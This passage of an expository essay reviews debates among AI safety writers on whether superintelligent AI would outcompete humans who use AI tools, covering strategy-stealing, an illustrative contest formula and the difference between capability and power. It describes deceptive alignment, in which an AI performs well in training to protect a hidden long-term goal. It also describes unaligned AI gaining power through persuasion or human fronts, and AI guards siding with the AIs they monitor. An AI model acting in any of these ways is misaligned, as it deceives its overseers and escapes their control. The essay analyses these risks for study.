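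Edelman replied that a company harmed by its AI would have good reason to fix the problem, as it would with a dishonest employee, and that some of the tampering would surely be discovered. Christiano thought companies might fix only the problems they could see, especially if their competitors did the same.

The second possibility is *deceptive alignment*. An AI that happened to have some long-term goal would have a reason to do well in training, because doing badly might lead its developers to change the goal. Its behaviour would then look like that of an AI that only wanted to do well at each task. Christiano gave this a 25 percent chance of becoming a serious problem soon enough to matter and resisting simple fixes. Edelman found it speculative but plausible, and added that it would have to happen extremely consistently to prove the essay wrong, because otherwise people could use the AIs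 without such goals. Christiano agreed that this would help, but warned that people might be unable to identify those AIs.

Barak answered that the work could be divided among several AIs, each trained separately to do well on its own measure. One could propose a feature for a website, another could write it and a third could look for bugs. People would judge every proposal by something they understood, such as how much faster the site became. Christiano liked the approach but compared it to people who know nothing about software overseeing Amazon's senior engineers, when those engineers care only about looking good that day. He was fairly optimistic that it could work somewhat beyond human level, but didn't know how far.

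Despite these objections, Barak and Edelman are right to compare AI with people who have short-term AI, because anyone who argues that AI will outcompete people has to explain why it would outcompete people with that help. Christiano didn't claim that AI would be much better at planning far ahead, and he even expected people to stay competitive for longer on big-picture questions. But the human-led company does well only if its AI staff work honestly for it, and the exchange doesn't settle whether they would. The inclusion argument depends on the same condition.

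Researchers could test the original claim by running pairs of companies with equal budgets, one led by a person with AI staff and the other by AI alone. If the all-AI company did better in 60 percent of the pairs, they would need about 100 pairs to be reasonably sure the difference wasn't luck. Simulated companies would be cheaper but less realistic. Kirgis and colleagues' research agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within hours, which is some evidence that AI agents were still poor strategists in mid-2026. On the other hand, a model beat trained investors in Csaszar and colleagues' Kickstarter forecasting experiment. Neither experiment included people working with the same AI, so they can't show which of the two companies would do better.

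### Agents, tools and services

Grace reaches a conclusion like Barak and Edelman's without relying on chaos. She argues that human ability keeps rising because people keep getting new tools. An AI agent that made pictures would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps barely faster than an artist in late 2022, who could use an image generator.

Grace accepts that agents may have some advantages. Developers might be unable to build a tool with the same abilities without producing an agent. An agent also knows the final goal and can fit every step to it, while a tool that handles one part of the job can't. People also find it easier to use their own abilities than to use a tool. Someone who multiplies quickly in their head may buy cheaper groceries, but anyone making a large financial decision has time to get out a calculator. She therefore expects agents to have a clear lead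 in fast-changing situations and perhaps only a small one in large projects such as advanced science.

Grace claims only that the gap between a person with AI tools and a superintelligent AI may be small, not that the person adds anything. In correspondence chess the gap is small, even though engines became so strong that a human partner added nothing and could make the play worse. A harder problem for the comparison with chess is that a player can close the gap by letting the engine play the whole game. No tool with only short-term goals could run a whole company this way. The person would have to combine the tools' work, and an AI agent with long-term goals might do that better.

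Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) questions the assumption that a superintelligence would be a single agent. It proposes a model called *comprehensive AI services*, in which many systems each provide some service and together cover every task. In a 2018 talk, which Effective Altruism published under the same title, Drexler explained that "comprehensive" corresponds to "general" in AGI. Agents would be among the products of this technology, and people could use them for particular jobs. If everyone could buy superhuman help with every task, a single superintelligent agent would have little advantage except in combining the services.

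Even if services could do all the useful work in the economy, some people would still want an agent. An investor might pay a great deal for one that could make money by any means, with almost no supervision. Such an agent would need long-term goals.

Four years after his report, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that his model fitted reality "quite well", although language models were very different from anything he had expected. The evidence since then is mixed. One general model can now do many jobs that might have been separate services, but companies mostly run it as many copies, each with its own task set by a person, which is close to what he described.

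### Copying the stronger side's strategy

If an AI finds a better strategy, people may be able to use it too. Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, considers an *unaligned* AI, one whose aims conflict with people's. He assumes that for any strategy it could use to gain flexible influence over the long-term future, a group of people with similar resources could use an analogous one and gain about as much. Influence is flexible if, like money, its owner can use it for almost any purpose later.

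The name comes from a proof about games such as tic-tac-toe. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could mark any square, ignore that mark and follow the same strategy as if playing second. If the strategy called for the square already marked, the first player could mark any other square instead. An extra mark never does harm, so the first player would also win every time. They can't both win, so the second player has no such strategy. But the proof doesn't show how the first player should play.

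The same idea would give people a lot of security if it applied to the world. Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1 percent of all resources and people control the rest. If the people form 99 groups, each as well equipped and as effective as the AI, the AI should end up with about 1 percent of the influence on average, however intelligent it is. To be as effective, each group would need an AI of similar ability working for it. Christiano offered this as an assumption for arguing that a particular safety method would turn out well, and he listed many ways it could fail.

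Some of them come from the kind of goal each side has. It is easier to build an AI, or an institution, for a goal that is easy to check, such as a growing bank balance, than for one that isn't, such as a good life for future generations. Groups also coordinate more easily around a simple goal.

People also have needs that an AI may not share, such as staying alive and keeping in touch with the world without being manipulated. During a pandemic, an AI might operate from sealed data centres, which people couldn't do without giving up too much. People also want to enjoy some of their resources now, while an AI that cared only about the distant future could save everything. Christiano thought this last difference would give the AI a one-time advantage but wouldn't fundamentally change the situation.

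The tic-tac-toe argument also works only if one side's gain is the other's loss. In the real world, an AI could threaten to destroy things that both sides value, and it would have the stronger bargaining position if it minded losing them less than humans did.

In the comments, Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, raised the further problem that people may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to steal it. Christiano answered that people's own AI would know as much as any unaligned AI about which resources are useful, so a person could ask it to gather them and remain in control. Dai objected that an AI that respects what its user wants will also respect the user's mistakes, which an unaligned competitor is free to exploit.

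### How resources make up for ability

Strategy-stealing assumes that people's AI is as good as its opponent. If it is worse, people need more resources to make up the difference. The following formula is an invented illustration of how this might work, similar to those that economists use for contests. Let *r* be the AI's share of all resources and *k* the number of times more effective it is with each unit of them. Then

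AI's chance of winning = *kr* / (*kr* + 1 − *r*).

| AI's effectiveness per unit, *k* | AI holds 1% of resources | AI holds 10% | AI holds 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 2% | 18% | 67% |
| 10 | 9% | 53% | 91% |
| 100 | 50% | 92% | 99% |

An AI that is ten times as effective as people wins about 9 percent of the time with 1 percent of the resources, and about 53 percent of the time with 10 percent. If better tools make people five times as effective, the AI's lead falls from tenfold to twofold, and its chance of winning with 10 percent of the resources drops from about 53 to 18 percent.

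Large projects suggest that resources can matter a lot. Grace points out that the Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann. An AI somewhat more intelligent than he was couldn't have replaced the other workers either. Many copies might have, but they would have needed a lot of hardware, which is itself a resource.

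*The bullseye framework* argues that the more intelligent side generally wins only if it has long enough to compete, and notes that a gorilla would easily beat Einstein in a cage fight. With enough time, the more intelligent side can overcome a disadvantage in resources. Suppose an AI starts with 1 percent of all resources and increases its holdings by 20 percent a year, while people increase theirs by 5 percent. If the AI were ten times as effective as people with the same resources, it would have an even chance of winning after about 17 years, when it held about 9 percent of the total. People who noticed the trend early could stop it with few resources.

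The formula also describes a single contest. If the AI could try again after each defeat, with a 9 percent chance every time, it would have a slightly better than even chance of winning at least once in eight attempts. People would have to win every time, unless a defeat left the AI without the resources to try again.

Other formulas would give different numbers. The stronger side wins more often when luck matters less, and squaring both sides' strength is one way to represent this. The AI's chance of winning with 1 percent of the resources then falls from 9 percent to about 1 percent, while its chance with 10 percent of the resources hardly changes.

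More important, every version assumes that *k* is finite, so that enough resources can make up for any lack of ability. That requires people to recognise the AI's moves and be able to answer them. If they can't, as with the air conditioner that a 10th-century observer wouldn't understand, extra resources may not improve their chances at all. Secrecy and surprise can have a similar effect. If people could use only a tenth of their resources before the contest ended, the tenfold AI with 1 percent of the resources would win half the time instead of 9 percent of the time. Strategy-stealing has the same weakness, because people can't copy a first strike after it has destroyed them.

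### Capability and power

*Capability* is what a system can do when it has the means, and *power* is the control it actually has over the world. A limit on one doesn't imply a limit on the other.

Even if nobody could ever build an AI more than slightly better than assisted humans at any task, a government could still put such an AI in charge of its army and power stations and then be unable to take them back. Human leaders hold great power without being far more capable than everyone else. The Swedish mayors in Barak and Edelman's data had scored only about 0.6 standard deviations above average. The essay's examples of people who have controlled nuclear weapons include Joseph Stalin and Kim Jong-un, and no test score would explain their power.

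A superintelligence could also have very little power, even with no limit on its capability. For example, it might run on a computer with no network connection, and its operators might let it answer only one yes-or-no question a day.

Grace makes a similar point about people. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while someone of average intelligence in 21st-century America can order drinks from across the ocean. Most of the modern person's power comes from living in a rich society that lets them own things and make agreements. An AI's power would likewise depend on what society let it do. If the money it earned went to its owners, it wouldn't get richer by doing good work.

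Capability can still help an AI gain power. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) defines advanced capability in terms of tasks that bring significant power to those who do them very well, such as military strategy, scientific research and persuasion. Refusing an AI a bank account might not stop it if it were persuasive enough. Kosoy noted that it could work through a human front, and that plenty of people would volunteer in return for wealth and status.

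Distrust, however, might keep an AI with only a small lead in capability from gaining any power. Barak thought that people would accept an AI as the leader of a company or country only if it were far better than human leaders. Grace expects companies to prefer people with tools for some jobs, even if an agent would do them slightly better, because nobody can be sure of the agent's goals. But the larger the agent's lead, the more companies lose by choosing people.

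Limits on power may also depend on AI. Barak and Edelman hope that people with short-term AI can make computer systems much harder to break into, which would also protect them against human criminals. Christiano worried that people would come to rely on AIs to guard against other AIs, and that the guards might side with the AIs they were meant to guard against. But he agreed that computer security is unusual because defenders might win even against a much more capable attacker. A program proven never to release certain files is as safe from a superintelligence as from anyone else, provided that the hardware behaves as the proof assumes. Kosoy pointed out that an attacker might find a fault in the hardware, and that nobody knows how to write such a proof for defences against a biological attack.
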